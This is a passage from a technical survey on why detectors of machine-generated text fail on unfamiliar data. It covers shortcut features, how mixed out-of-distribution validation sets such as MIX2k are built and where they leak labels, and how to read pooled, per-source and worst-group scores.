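To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the detector that attains $\lambda$. If $h$ is wrong on a target text, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $R_T(h)$ is at most $R_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most the middle term. On the source they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree there at a rate of at most $R_S(h)+R_S(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound.

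In the toy example, let the class contain only the paragraph detector and the wording detector. Both have $R_S=0$, and $\lambda=0$ because the wording detector is perfect everywhere. The two never disagree on the source and disagree on half of the target texts, so the middle term is 0.5 and the bound on each detector's target error is 50%. The paragraph detector's target error is exactly 50%, while the wording detector's is zero. The bound doesn't distinguish them either, because it uses only the source error of each individual detector.

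Training a detector to a near-perfect held-out score reduces $R_S$ but doesn't change the other two terms. With a model as flexible as RoBERTa, the class probably contains many pairs of classifiers that agree on the source data but disagree on much of the target data. The bound may then exceed 1, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't be higher than 1.

### Which features do detectors rely on?

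Xia and colleagues looked for language features that might explain why detectors fail on other data. For each of 80 features, such as the share of verbs in the passive voice, they measured the gap between human and machine texts in the training data and subtracted the same gap in the test data. They then correlated this difference with detectors' accuracy across pairs of training and test conditions. When the generator changed, the strongest correlation was 0.416, for past-tense verbs, which accounts for about 17% of the variance in accuracy. The strongest correlation was 0.296 when the text type changed, for the passive voice, and 0.116 when the prompt changed.

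Within a single generator and text type, some correlations across prompts were above 0.7, including one for the number of short sentences in reviews written by a Llama model. But each correlation was calculated from only 36 pairs of prompts, and Xia and colleagues report the best of their 80 measures each time. If all 80 were independent noise, the best would typically reach about 0.43. The highest correlations are well above that, but many others are not.

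After Xia and colleagues corrected for testing many measures, none remained significant for changes of text type, where accuracy fell most. They suggest that broad shifts caused the drop rather than one dominant cue. The lack of significant results may also be due to the smaller number of comparisons. Four text types and seven generators give 112 pairs for changes of text type, against 196 for changes of generator. Under the strictest correction, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.32 with 112 pairs but only 0.24 with 196, so the passive voice, at 0.296, would have been significant with 196 pairs.

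Another problem is that the shift is defined so that going from news to reviews gives the negative of going from reviews to news, apart from sampling noise. A correlation with this shift can reflect only differences between the two directions of transfer. If a mismatch in the passive voice lowered accuracy equally both ways, the correlation would be zero. The weak overall correlations may therefore understate how much these features matter. Even a strong correlation would not show that detectors use a feature, because text types that differ in their use of the passive voice also differ in vocabulary and subject. Xia and colleagues write that establishing a cause would take controlled interventions.

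SHAP, the best-known attribution method, divides a detector's output on a text among its input features. Pudasaini and colleagues trained four conventional classifiers on 30 measures of style and applied SHAP to them. For the PAN 2025 data, the most influential feature was by far the variety of parts of speech. For the Task 1 data, the leading features were the number of paragraphs and how much a text shrinks under file compression. They conclude that the detectors learned the quirks of each dataset rather than machine authorship.

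The error counts fit the toy example closely. On 10,000 test texts, the best detector trained on the Task 1 data flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts (74%) as machine-written and missed only 139 of 6,280 machine texts. The median number of paragraphs was 17 in the human texts it cleared, but 1 in both the human texts it flagged and the machine texts it caught. The number of paragraphs often depends on the website a text came from and the script that extracted it.

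The comparison between datasets is less reliable. Pudasaini and colleagues define part-of-speech variety as the entropy of a text's grammatical tags, which averages 2.3 on PAN and about 12 on Task 1. An entropy of 12 bits would require at least 4,096 different tags, and English tag sets have a few dozen. The measure probably differed between the two datasets, which may account for some of the loss when PAN-trained detectors were tested on Task 1 texts. Averaging the four PAN-trained classifiers also gave an F1 of 0.946 on Ghostbuster, a third collection, which would be surprising if they had learned only PAN's quirks.

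Even a sound SHAP analysis can show only that a detector's output depends on a feature such as paragraphing, not that the detector would do better on other data without that dependence. When two features nearly always occur together, the credit each one gets also depends on what the method substitutes for a feature it hides. Finding the cause of a failure requires an experiment, such as removing the paragraph breaks and measuring the detector's accuracy again.

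### Changing the text, the network or the training data

Dingfelder and Riess trained RoBERTa on the Claude-instant part of DetectRL, where it reached 99.9% accuracy. When they put a typical chatbot opening in front of 560 human texts, the detector labelled 492 of them as machine-generated. A detector trained on a cleaned version of the data mislabelled only 16, so the opening clearly caused the first detector's errors.

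The opening did not necessarily cause failures elsewhere. Dingfelder and Riess also trained one detector on Claude-instant's original scientific abstracts and another on cleaned ones, and tested both on other subjects and generators. The AUROC was 0.878 with the original abstracts and about 0.85 with the cleaned ones, so removing the shortcut did not improve transfer. The detector trained on the original abstracts did equally well whether or not the test texts had been cleaned, so it must have learned other cues besides the opening, some of which may also have been shortcuts.

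In *How to Generalize the Detection of AI-Generated Text*, Borile and Abrate (2025) fine-tuned BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa, on student essays about two topics. They then looked for "confounding neurons", internal units that respond strongly to topic keywords in both human and machine essays. Setting about 20 of the 36,864 units they examined to zero, without retraining, raised accuracy by up to 6.9 percentage points on new topics or collections, while setting random units to zero made almost no difference. Some of the detector's mistakes on new text therefore depend on units that track the topic.

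The gains are small compared with the losses, and accuracy on the five test sets still ranged from about 66% to 95%, against more than 97% on held-out essays from the training topics. Borile and Abrate also got similar gains by removing 30% of the units under a different ranking, which makes it less clear that the problem lies in a small number of units. When they defined topics automatically, and the topics happened to separate human from machine essays, suppressing the corresponding units lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 5.2 points. In such data, a unit can carry information about both topic and authorship.

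Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, call this kind of evidence observational, which seems too harsh, since switching off a unit is an intervention. They make a better point when they say that nobody had tested whether a small set of units is enough to produce a "machine" verdict. They trained simple linear classifiers on the internal values of an unmodified BERT and selected 45 to 62 values per generator that were consistently useful. Copying such values from a machine text into a human one changed 1% to 8% of verdicts, at least ten times as many as copying random values did. But replacing the selected values with their averages left accuracy largely intact.

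The evidence of authorship is thus spread over many internal values, most of which are dispensable. If detectors generally have this many substitutes, that would help explain why deleting one shortcut changes so little. Different generators also share some of the evidence. On generator families that were not used to select the values, the chosen values kept 86% to 94% of the full set's accuracy. But all the texts came from a single benchmark, RAID, so the shared evidence may include traces of how its builders collected the data.

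The most direct way to test this explanation is to change the training data. Park and colleagues started with a RoBERTa detector trained on HC3 and searched for extra instructions that made ChatGPT's answers harder for it to recognise. On questions from ELI5, its AUROC fell from 0.982 to 0.625 for one version of ChatGPT. A zero-shot detector based on perplexity fell further, from 0.972 to 0.557, so this result alone doesn't show that the prompts behind HC3 were the problem. In the other five comparisons, covering two ChatGPT versions and three sets of tasks, the trained detector lost more than the perplexity detector, but Park and colleagues had chosen the instructions to defeat the trained one. Stronger evidence is that further training on texts written under such instructions improved detection across other generators, tasks and attacks. Additional training of any kind might account for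 part of this improvement, but the improvement is what we would expect if a narrow choice of prompts had caused some of the failures.

### Why unfamiliar human writing can look machine-made

On new text, detectors often make far more mistakes on one class, human or machine, than on the other. Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Human Texts Are Outliers*, attribute this to sampling. Text from a few generators is fairly uniform, so a dataset can cover it well. Human writing varies by author, genre, period and purpose, and no dataset covers more than a small part of it. A detector trained on that part may put the boundary between human and machine text in the wrong place for other human writing.

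They support this with a theorem about the cross-entropy loss, the training loss described earlier. Let $P_H$ be the distribution of human texts in training, $\hat P_H$ the distribution in the world, and $q_H$ the share of human texts. Then for any small amount $\Delta$ there is a classifier whose training loss is within about $\Delta$ of the best possible, but whose loss in the world exceeds the best possible by at least about

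$$q_H\,(D+1)\,\Delta,\qquad D+1=\int\frac{\hat P_H(x)^2}{P_H(x)}\,dx$$

The integral is large when some kind of writing is common in the world and rare in training. Suppose a tenth of all human writing is of a kind that makes up a thousandth of the human training texts. Then $D+1$ is about 10.8, and if the two classes are equally common, the excess loss in the world is more than five times the excess loss in training. The proof constructs a classifier that concentrates its mistakes where training texts are scarce.

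The theorem doesn't fully support the argument, because it proves only that a badly generalising classifier exists, which the toy example already showed, and not that training will find it. It also assumes that a given text is as likely to be machine-written in the world as in training. If the overall shares of human and machine text are fixed, the two must then shift together. For example, if a certain kind of human text is ten times as common in the world as in training, the corresponding machine text must be too. The theorem therefore can't express the idea that human writing varies more than machine writing.

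Using the MAGE dataset, under its earlier name DeepFake, Zeng and colleagues trained a model to draw all machine texts towards one point in its internal space and to treat distance from that point as a sign of human authorship. In one test they drew the human texts together instead. The AUROC was 0.938 when human texts were the outliers and 0.696 when machine texts were. On this dataset, at least, machine text is much easier to group around one point than human text, even though it comes from 27 generators.

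Their evidence that the approach beats ordinary classification is weaker. The full method, which also uses the human training texts to push the classes apart, had an AUROC of 0.983, against 0.890 for a standard classification layer. But the plain RoBERTa detector of Shen and colleagues reached 0.982 on MAGE's test texts, so 0.890 looks like a poor baseline. On unfamiliar subjects, the best version of the method reached 0.980, against 0.765 for DeTeCtive, an earlier trained detector, but Shen and colleagues' detector averaged 0.934 on subjects left out of its training. The subsets may differ, but the advantage over a well-trained ordinary detector is probably much smaller than the reported gaps.

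Treating all unfamiliar text as human also makes a detector likely to miss text from new generators, since that text is unfamiliar too. All three versions of the method had lower AUROCs on unseen generators (0.902 to 0.952) than on unseen subjects (0.960 to 0.980).

An ordinary detector has no such fixed default. If its shortcut is a mark of the human training texts, such as many paragraphs, it classifies human writing without that mark as machine text. Pudasaini and colleagues' detector flagged 2,753 human texts for this reason. If the shortcut is a mark of the machine texts, such as a chatbot's opening phrase, machine texts without it can pass as human. That would explain why, when Baidya and colleagues moved detectors from HC3 to ELI5, some wrongly flagged human text while others mainly missed machine text. Human writing is more varied than machine writing, so there is always a risk of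 flagging it wrongly, but the direction of the errors also depends on which class the shortcut marks.

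## How is a mixed out-of-distribution validation set built?

If a shortcut works throughout a detector's own dataset, testing can reveal it only on text where it fails. Nobody knows in advance which shortcuts a detector has learned, so people build mixed validation sets from many collections, hoping that no shortcut works in all of them. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on which texts they include and in what proportions.

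### MIX and its small sample, MIX2k

Macko, Moro and Srba (2025), in *Increasing the Robustness of the Fine-tuned Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, built a mixture called MIX while training detectors on nearly a million texts. The training data covered 44 languages and 16 generators but only two kinds of writing, news and social media posts. To choose checkpoints on text that was mostly unlike this, they turned to 18 existing datasets. Some came from earlier detection research, such as TweepFake (tweets), SynSciPass (academic papers) and RuATD (Russian texts). Others, such as the Wikipedia collection WikiText, came from other fields. The procedure had five steps:

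1. Take at most 5,000 texts per label from each language or source.
2. Put everything in one format, with the text, its label, its source and, where available, its language and subject.
3. Remove duplicate texts.
4. Sample at random down to about 100,000 texts per class. This is MIX.
5. Sample 1,000 texts per class. This is MIX2k.

The cap of 5,000 keeps large datasets, such as the translation-based collection MTG with its 6.9 million samples, from dominating small ones. But the cap applies to languages and sources, so it does not give the 18 datasets equal weight. A class of 100,000 needs at least 20 groups of 5,000 texts, so some datasets must have supplied more than one group. A dataset in five languages could supply 25,000 texts with the same label, a quarter of a class. The human class has only 99,759 texts, which suggests that the human texts ran out and that random sampling reduced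 only the machine class.

MIX2k is small because Macko and colleagues scored their larger detectors on it after every 200 training steps, and scoring 200,000 texts that often would have been very slow. They count about 75 generators and 7 languages in it, an average of 13 machine texts per generator, which is too few to score generators separately. KInIT's *V3.1 Výskumná správa o modeloch a metódach robustnej detekcie strojovo-generovaného textu* (2026), a report from the Slovak institute where they work, gives the number of generators as 50. The counts may differ because only one of them treats sizes or versions of the same model as separate generators.

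Macko and colleagues published the code that builds MIX but not the texts, because the component datasets have different licences. Anyone who wants MIX has to collect the components again, and would get a slightly different mixture if any of the downloads had changed or disappeared.

### What a mixture can vary

A builder can vary at least seven things, and a drop in score suggests something different for each.

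| Dimension | How to vary it | What a drop suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Add model families absent from training | Reliance on the habits of particular models |
| Subject | Add other kinds of text, such as essays or reviews | Reliance on the vocabulary or layout of one genre |
| Language | Add related and unrelated languages, in several scripts | Reliance on cues tied to a language or alphabet |
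| Prompt | Ask for the same text in different ways | Reliance on the output of one kind of request |
| Length | Include both posts and long articles | Reliance on length, or on cues that need a long text |
| Human source | Use other authors, periods and websites | A tendency to flag unfamiliar human writing |
| Later editing | Have people or models revise the texts | Reliance on surface traces that editing removes |

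Choosing languages carefully can make a validation set more informative. In *MULTITuDE*, Macko, Moro and colleagues (2023) used news text and the same eight generators across 11 languages. They trained detectors on English, Spanish and Russian, and tested them on two languages related to each, as well as on Arabic and Chinese. Czech and Ukrainian are both related to Russian, but only Ukrainian shares its script, so comparing them helps separate the effect of script from that of language family. Detectors trained on English had an average F1 of 0.93 on English and 0.69 on the other languages. Unlike the competition results in the second section, this comparison is controlled, but the average includes some base models pretrained almost entirely on English, for which a large drop is expected.

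A related language is not always a good substitute for the one a user cares about. When KInIT compared training languages from central Europe, Croatian transferred worst to Slovene, although the two are closely related. The best results on Slovene required Polish or Czech in the training data. Text length may also matter. In the same report, most detectors did better on news than on social media posts, but two ready-made ones did the opposite, apparently because their training texts were short.

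Text that has been edited after it was first written is harder to classify, and its correct label can be unclear. *LLM-as-a-Coauthor* (2024) introduced MixSet, 3,600 texts that combine human and machine writing, each altered by a model or by hand. *Beemo* pairs the output of ten open models with versions revised by expert editors, and adds 13,100 versions revised by other models. Before adding such texts to a two-class mixture, the builder has to decide how much revision changes a label, and the training data has to follow the same rule.

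It is also easy to vary two dimensions at once by accident. Wang and colleagues found that MixSet was the hardest part of their English final test. It contained genres missing from the training data, such as emails, speeches and game reviews, but many of its texts had also been revised. They suggest both as reasons for the difficulty, but the test can't separate their effects because no part of it had the new genres without the revision.

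### Leaving out one part at a time

The usual alternative to a mixture is to build one large dataset and leave out a different part in each round of training. *MAGE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) did this for domains and for generators, as part of eight test settings, or testbeds. It treated each of its ten sources of human text as a domain and sorted its 27 generators into seven groups by developer. The table shows the results of its best detector, a fine-tuned Longformer (a pretrained model for long documents).

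| Testbed | Human recall | Machine recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One domain, one generator | 97.3% | 95.9% | 0.99 |
| 2. All domains, one generator group | 95.3% | 96.9% | 0.99 |
| 3. One domain, all generators | 89.8% | 97.2% | 0.99 |
| 4. All domains, all generators | 82.8% | 98.3% | 0.99 |
| 5. Generator group left out of training | 83.3% | 89.9% | 0.95 |
| 6. Domain left out of training | 38.1% | 98.8% | 0.93 |
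| 7. Four new datasets, with machine texts by GPT-4 | 52.5% | 99.1% | 0.94 |
| 8. Testbed 7 with paraphrased texts added | 52.2% | 81.7% | 0.75 |

These figures are dated, since the newest generator in them is GPT-4. The best known is from testbed 6, where the detector misclassified 61.95% of human texts from domains it had not trained on. As with Shen and colleagues' RoBERTa detector, the threshold caused most of the errors. Li and colleagues adjusted it using 0.1% of the texts from the new domains, which for one domain meant four texts. This raised recall on human texts to 82.9% and lowered recall on machine texts to 80.5%.

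The new threshold also worked on testbed 7, where the two recalls became 88.8% and 84.1%. But on testbed 8 it cut machine recall from 81.7% to 37.1%. In that testbed, a model had paraphrased both human and machine texts, and Li and colleagues counted all the paraphrases as machine-generated. A threshold that avoids flagging unfamiliar human writers can thus miss most paraphrased text, and a validation set without paraphrases would not have revealed this.

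The testbeds are ordered from few changes to many, but those with more changes are not always harder. Testbed 7 changes both the domain and the generator, yet the detector did better on it than on testbed 6, which changes only the domain. This is probably due to the choice of domains. Within testbed 6, the average of the two recalls ranged from 51.5% on ROCStories, a collection of very short stories, to 84.4% on scientific abstracts, so the four new datasets in testbed 7 could easily be easier than the ten that Li and colleagues left out in turn for testbed 6.

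Leaving out one part of the data isolates that part's effect only if the parts differ in nothing else. In testbed 5, machine recall was 99.6% on text from the research group EleutherAI's models and 77.7% on text from OpenAI's. Li and colleagues had asked most models only to continue the opening of a human text. They gave OpenAI's models two further kinds of prompt, one with a topic and one that also described the source to imitate. Leaving out OpenAI's models therefore removed those prompts from the training data too. Recall was 83.3% on OpenAI's continuations alone and 66.9% on text from the most detailed prompts, so both the generator and the prompt seem to have affected it.

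Leave-one-out testing has two further limits. First, it requires training a new detector each time, 17 in all for testbeds 5 and 6, and none of them is the one a developer would release, which would presumably be trained on all the data. The results therefore describe a training method, whereas a mixture from elsewhere can test the finished detector. Second, all the parts come from the same builders, who used the same prompts and clean-up scripts, so any shortcut those scripts created would be present in both the training and test data in every round. MIX combines data from many builders with different habits, but a poor score on it gives little indication of the cause because nearly everything has changed at once.

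### Old generators

Fifteen of the 18 datasets in MIX date from 2022 or earlier. Only AuTexTification, InTheWild and MGTBench are recent enough to include text from ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. A mixture of 75 generators can still cover a narrow range of quality and style if most of them are this old.

This could distort the choice of checkpoint as well as the score. David found that a detector trained on one OpenAI model often did poorly on text from models released two years earlier or later. If a developer trains on current models and validates on MIX2k, the best-scoring checkpoint may be the one that happens to detect GPT-2 text, an ability few users need.

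Newly generated text can lower detectors' scores. *MAGA-Bench* (2026) generated machine text designed to be closer to human writing, partly by using detectors' verdicts to train the generator. This text reduced the AUROC of selected existing detectors by 8.13% on average. Because the aim was to make detection harder, the drop does not measure how much ordinary progress in language models would lower scores. It does show that a detector's score on older machine text can overstate its performance on text available now.

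### When the source gives away the label

A mixture can also give away its labels through the identity of its components, if some of them contain only one class. Several components of MIX appear to have this problem:

- Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, built WikiText from Wikipedia articles that met the site's "Good" or "Featured" standard. All of it is human text.
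- *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (Fan, Lewis and Dauphin, 2018) introduced WritingPrompts, a set of stories by Reddit users from which the researchers removed posts by bots. This too is human text.
- The samples that OpenAI released with GPT-3 are unprompted output from the model, so they are all machine text.
- The *WELFake dataset for fake news detection in text data* (Verma, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) separates real news from fake news. It has no machine-generated class.
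- MTG has no labels for human and machine authorship at all.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let $w$ be the share of texts that come from one-class sources, and suppose that every other source is half human and half machine. A rule that knows only where a text came from is always right on the one-class sources and right half the time on the rest, so its accuracy is

$$w+\frac{1-w}{2}=\frac{1+w}{2}$$

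If WikiText, WritingPrompts, WELFake and the GPT-3 samples each contributed 5,000 texts to MIX, $w$ would be 10% and the rule would be 55% accurate. If MTG also added 5,000 texts in each of its five languages, all with the same label, $w$ would rise to 22.5% and accuracy to 61%. The real figure could be higher or lower, depending on how many texts each component supplied, but 61% is not far below the 70% that Macko reports for his best detector on MIX2k.

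A detector does not train on its validation set, so it can't learn from MIX2k to label all encyclopaedia-like prose as human. But validating on MIX2k can still raise the ranking of a checkpoint that does this. Such a checkpoint would get every WikiText example right, and WikiText has no machine-written articles to expose the mistake. The standard versions of WikiText also replace rare words, up to 2.6% of all tokens, with a placeholder, which gives a detector another irrelevant cue. Other components of MIX2k may contain machine text in a similar style, which would reduce the problem. The builder can check this by counting the human and machine texts for each source and genre.

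### Wrong labels and hidden overlap

WELFake marks fake news as 0 and real news as 1, while detectors usually use 0 for human and 1 for machine. Copying the column unchanged would therefore label real news articles as machine text. Macko and colleagues do not describe how they converted each component's labels, so this error is worth checking for but is not known to have occurred.

MTG is harder to fix because neither label, human or machine, suits it. Chen, Song and colleagues (2021), in *MTG*, used Google Translate to translate English datasets into German, French, Spanish and Chinese. Human experts then checked and corrected 20,000 samples for each task and language. A corrected translation of a human sentence has a human author, a machine translator and a human editor. The MULTITuDE paper, whose authors include all three of MIX's builders, had already described a dataset made this way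 as less useful for detection because of the noise. MTG is also probably the main source of German and French in MIX, so a score on those languages may mostly reflect how a detector treats translations.

Chen and colleagues took their English summaries from CNN/DailyMail, a news collection that MIX also includes separately. Removing duplicates can catch an English summary that appears twice, but it won't match the summary with its German translation. The mixture may therefore contain fewer independent texts than it seems to.

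Overlap with the training data is more serious. It depends on the detector, so a mixture can be out-of-distribution only relative to a particular detector's training data. MAGE took human texts from WritingPrompts, ROCStories and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. WritingPrompts is a component of MIX, and MTG draws on the other two, so a detector trained on MAGE has been trained on some of the same sources as MIX. Macko and colleagues trained their detectors on news and social media posts, and MIX contains several news collections and a set of tweets. They describe MIX2k as "mostly" out-of-distribution, which is fair.

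Macko and colleagues chose checkpoints on MIX2k and then also used the full MIX as one of their two out-of-distribution test sets. MIX2k is only 1% of the size of MIX, so few of the test texts had influenced the choice. But the choice favoured checkpoints that did well on these 18 datasets, so their scores on MIX may be somewhat higher than on a mixture of other datasets. The other test set, from the SemEval-2024 competition, is less affected by this bias.

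### A better procedure

A builder can best prevent overlap before sampling, by listing the original sources of the human texts and the families of generators, and assigning each one to training, validation or the final test. The list should give the source where each text first appeared, so that CNN/DailyMail texts taken from MTG still count as CNN/DailyMail. Generators should be grouped by the model they derive from as well as by developer. MAGE, by contrast, puts T0 and FLAN-T5 in different groups, although both derive from Google's T5. Each human text should also stay in the same split as its machine counterparts, as in MULTITuDE, which keeps all texts with the same title together.

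This separation leaves many combinations of source and generator unused. Suppose a builder has every generator write counterparts for every source, then assigns 60% of the sources and 60% of the generators to training, 20% of each to validation, and 20% of each to the final test. Training gets 36% of the possible combinations, validation and the final test get 4% each, and 56% are left over. Some of the leftover combinations pair familiar sources with new generators, or new sources with familiar generators. These show the effect of changing only the generator or only the source, provided that the human texts were not part of the training data. A builder can thus get much of the diagnostic value of leave-one-out testing without training 17 detectors.

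Within each source, the human and machine texts should match in number, length and formatting, and should go through the same clean-up script. A human-only collection such as WikiText can still be useful if the builder has several models write counterparts to its articles, using several kinds of prompt. The builder should then train a very simple classifier on only source, length and layout. If it scores well above 50% on balanced classes, those features still partly predict the labels. Some differences in length or layout may be real features of machine writing, such as shorter paragraphs, but the builder should know how much of a detector's score they could explain.

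Human texts need a reliable origin. MixSet takes its human texts from collections made before language models were in wide use, so they are unlikely to be machine-written. But Li and colleagues point out that generators may have trained on such public texts, so detectors may behave differently on new writing. A good mixture would therefore also include some recent human texts whose authorship somebody can vouch for, such as essays that students wrote under supervision.

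Finally, the builder needs to replace the machine texts regularly. If the human texts and prompts stay the same and current models write the new machine texts, any change in machine recall at a fixed threshold comes from the generators. The old machine texts are worth keeping as a separate block, because people still run older models and a detector tuned to the newest ones may no longer catch the older models' output.

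## How should scores on a mixed set be read?

A developer who tests a detector on MIX2k usually gets one number, such as an accuracy of 70%. That number averages over 18 datasets and about 75 generators, so two detectors with very different weaknesses can get the same score. Scoring each dataset or generator separately helps only if each has enough texts.

### Sampling error

MIX2k has about 13 machine texts per generator. If a detector's true recall on a generator is $p$, the standard error of the recall measured on $n$ texts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 0.14 for $p=0.6$ and $n=13$. If a detector catches 8 of 13 texts, the 95% interval for its recall is about 0.36 to 0.82.

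Comparing generators makes the problem worse. Even if the true recall is 0.6 for all 75 generators, there is a 91% chance that the detector catches 4 or fewer of the 13 texts for at least one generator, and a 99% chance that it catches 11 or more for at least one. A table of results would seem to show that some generators are harder to detect than others, even though the true recall is the same for all of them.

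The overall recall is more precise. For this particular mixture of generators, a recall of 0.6 on 1,000 texts has a standard error of about 0.015. For generators in general, though, the sample is closer to 75 generators than to 1,000 texts. If recall has a standard deviation of 0.3 between generators, which is about right for one detector described below, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3^2}{75}+\frac{0.24-0.3^2}{1000}}\approx 0.037$$

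Even this assumes that the 75 are a random sample of the generators people use, and most of those in MIX2k are old.

False positive rates are also uncertain. Ten false positives in 1,000 human texts give a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. This uncertainty also affects metrics that set the threshold on the test texts, because a few unusual human texts can move the threshold. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect for eight zero-shot detectors by repeatedly resampling the test texts. On 2,000 human and 2,000 machine texts, twice as many of each as in MIX2k, the simplest detector had a TPR of 15.2% at 5% FPR, with a 95% interval from 8.3% to 24.3%. With a threshold fixed in advance, the interval would be only about 13.6% to 16.8%, so most of the uncertainty comes from the threshold.

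### Pooled scores and scores for each source

Suppose a detector gives every human text from source A a score of 0.1 and every machine text from A a score of 0.4. For source B, the scores are 0.6 and 0.9. The AUROC is 1 within each source. If the sources are the same size, pooling them gives four equally common pairings, by source, of a machine text with a human text. The machine text scores higher in three, but a machine text from A (0.4) scores lower than a human text from B (0.6), so the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

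In general, let $m_i$ be the share of the machine texts that come from source $i$, $h_j$ the share of the human texts that come from source $j$, and $A_{ij}$ the AUROC for machine texts from $i$ against human texts from $j$. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\sum_i\sum_j m_i\,h_j\,A_{ij}$$

With 18 balanced sources of equal size, only one in 18 pairs of a machine-written and a human-written text comes from a single source. The pooled AUROC therefore mostly reflects comparisons across sources, such as a machine-written tweet against a human-written encyclopaedia article.

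Pooling can also raise the AUROC. Suppose 90% of the texts from A are human, 90% of those from B are machine-generated, and a detector gives every text from A a score of 0.1 and every text from B a score of 0.9. The AUROC within each source is 0.5, because all the texts there have the same score. The pooled AUROC is 0.90, because the detector ranks 81% of the human-machine pairs correctly and ties on another 18%. This is a milder form of the problem with one-class sources in MIX.

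Whether the pooled AUROC is relevant depends on how the user will set the threshold. An online platform that applies one threshold to every kind of text needs scores that are comparable across sources. With the detector in the first example, any threshold that flags some texts but not all would miss half of the machine texts, flag half of the human ones, or both. The pooled AUROC of 0.75 reflects this, although the platform's mix of sources may differ from the test set's. A university that checks only essays can set its threshold on essays, so it should look at the AUROC within essays. A user who handles several known kinds of text can set a threshold for each, given enough human texts of each kind.

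### Averages and the worst group

*Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) shows how much the averaging method can matter. The researchers trained detectors on HC3 Plus, an extension of HC3 with rewritten texts, and tested them on the English part of M4, which has five sources and eight generators. The table compares two detectors that each combine a pretrained model with 30 measures of style.

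| Texts from | Number of texts | BERT: correct | DeBERTa: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12,583 | 93.0% | 69.4% |
| ChatGPT | 12,581 | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| Cohere | 10,142 | 90.2% | 98.2% |
| Davinci | 12,586 | 84.7% | 95.5% |
| Flan-T5 | 6,000 | 80.3% | 93.2% |
| Dolly | 9,288 | 65.4% | 87.0% |
| Dolly 2 | 3,000 | 48.8% | 69.8% |
| BLOOMZ | 12,000 | 29.8% | 79.8% |
| LLaMA | 586 | 12.8% | 95.2% |

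The BERT detector's recall on machine texts is 73% if every text counts equally, 64% if every generator counts equally, and 13% on LLaMA, the generator it detects least well. The set has so few LLaMA texts that catching all of them would raise the 73% figure by only 0.8 points.

The choice of average changes which detector comes first. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the recall on human texts and the recall on machine texts. BERT scores 81.9% and DeBERTa 82.4% when it is averaged over the five sources, but BERT scores 82.9% and DeBERTa 80.4% when it is calculated from all the texts together. DeBERTa does best on peer reviews, which make up a fifth of the average over sources but only 4% of the texts.

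The average score over all texts is useful when the mix resembles the texts the detector will be used on. The score on the worst group matters more when writers can choose their generator, since someone who wants to avoid detection can pick the one the detector misses. It also matters when the texts are grouped by type of human author, because the average can look good even when one group receives most of the false accusations.

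The worst group's score can also be misleading, because the lowest of many noisy estimates is usually too low, as the example of 75 identical generators showed. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 at a recall of 0.6 takes 96 texts per generator, or 7,200 machine texts for 75 generators. Groups may also differ in ways their names don't indicate. All the LLaMA texts in M4 are peer reviews, so BERT's 12.8% may partly reflect the type of text.

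An improvement in both the average and the worst group can still leave some users worse off. Shen and colleagues adapted their MAGE detector to each new subject area with ten human and ten machine texts from it. The average TPR at 1% FPR rose from 0.588 to 0.625, and the lowest rose from 0.274 to 0.446. But the TPR on answers from ELI5 fell from 0.662 to 0.484.

### When human texts tie at the top score

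Saturation can make the TPR at a fixed FPR drop to zero. Suppose a detector gives a score of exactly 1 to all 1,000 machine texts and to 60 of 1,000 human texts, and less than 1 to the rest. A threshold of 1 catches every machine text but has an FPR of 6%. Any higher threshold flags nothing, so the best TPR with an FPR of at most 5% is zero. The AUROC is still 0.97, since ties count half. With 50 tied human texts instead of 60, the TPR at 5% FPR would be 100%.

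The result also depends on how the evaluator's software treats ties. Some programs draw a straight line between the two available points, which would give a TPR of 83% here. A user could achieve that rate only by flagging five-sixths of the tied texts at random. Tang and colleagues consider only thresholds that equal an actual score, plus one above all the scores, so their rule would give a TPR of zero.

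Macko and colleagues report zeros of this kind. On both of their out-of-distribution test sets, three of their six detectors had a TPR of 0.0000 at 5% FPR, though one of the three had an AUROC of 0.892 on the SemEval-2024 data. They explain that no threshold gave their baseline an FPR of 5%. The baseline flagged 40% of the human texts in MIX even at a threshold of 0.999, which supports this explanation.

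Rounding can create such ties. Many systems run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with no values between about 0.996 and 1, so a score above 0.998 rounds to 1. The toy detector in the third section gave human reviews a score of 0.9997 and machine reviews 0.99995, for an AUROC of 1. In bfloat16 both scores would be 1 and the AUROC would be 0.5. Macko and colleagues trained their smaller detectors with 16-bit numbers, so rounding may have contributed, although they do not name a cause. An evaluator can check for the problem by counting the human texts that share the top score. Ranking texts by the sum inside $\sigma$, stored at higher precision, avoids it.

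A TPR near zero can also occur without ties. When Tang and colleagues tested Binoculars on machine texts that a model had expanded, its AUROC was 0.776 but its TPR at 5% FPR was 0.3%. Binoculars scores have no upper limit where they could pile up, so the more likely explanation is that some human texts had the most machine-like scores.

### The same ranking with a different threshold

SemEval-2026 Task 13 was a competition to detect machine-generated code. In its first subtask, entrants had to decide whether a person or a language model had written each snippet. The 500,000 training snippets were in Python, C++ and Java, and 91.5% of them were in Python. The test set added JavaScript, Go, PHP, C# and C. The organisers ranked entries by macro F1.

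Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) fine-tuned eight language models for this subtask in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*. To choose checkpoints, they combined the official validation data with an out-of-distribution sample the organisers released. They took at most 1,000 snippets for each combination of language and generator, then sampled 1,000 per class. The resulting set is the same size as MIX2k and serves the same purpose. The table gives macro F1 on the official test set for the five models they report at two thresholds.

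| Model | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.480 | 0.698 |
| CodeGemma-1.1-7B | 0.542 | 0.646 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 0.596 | 0.644 |
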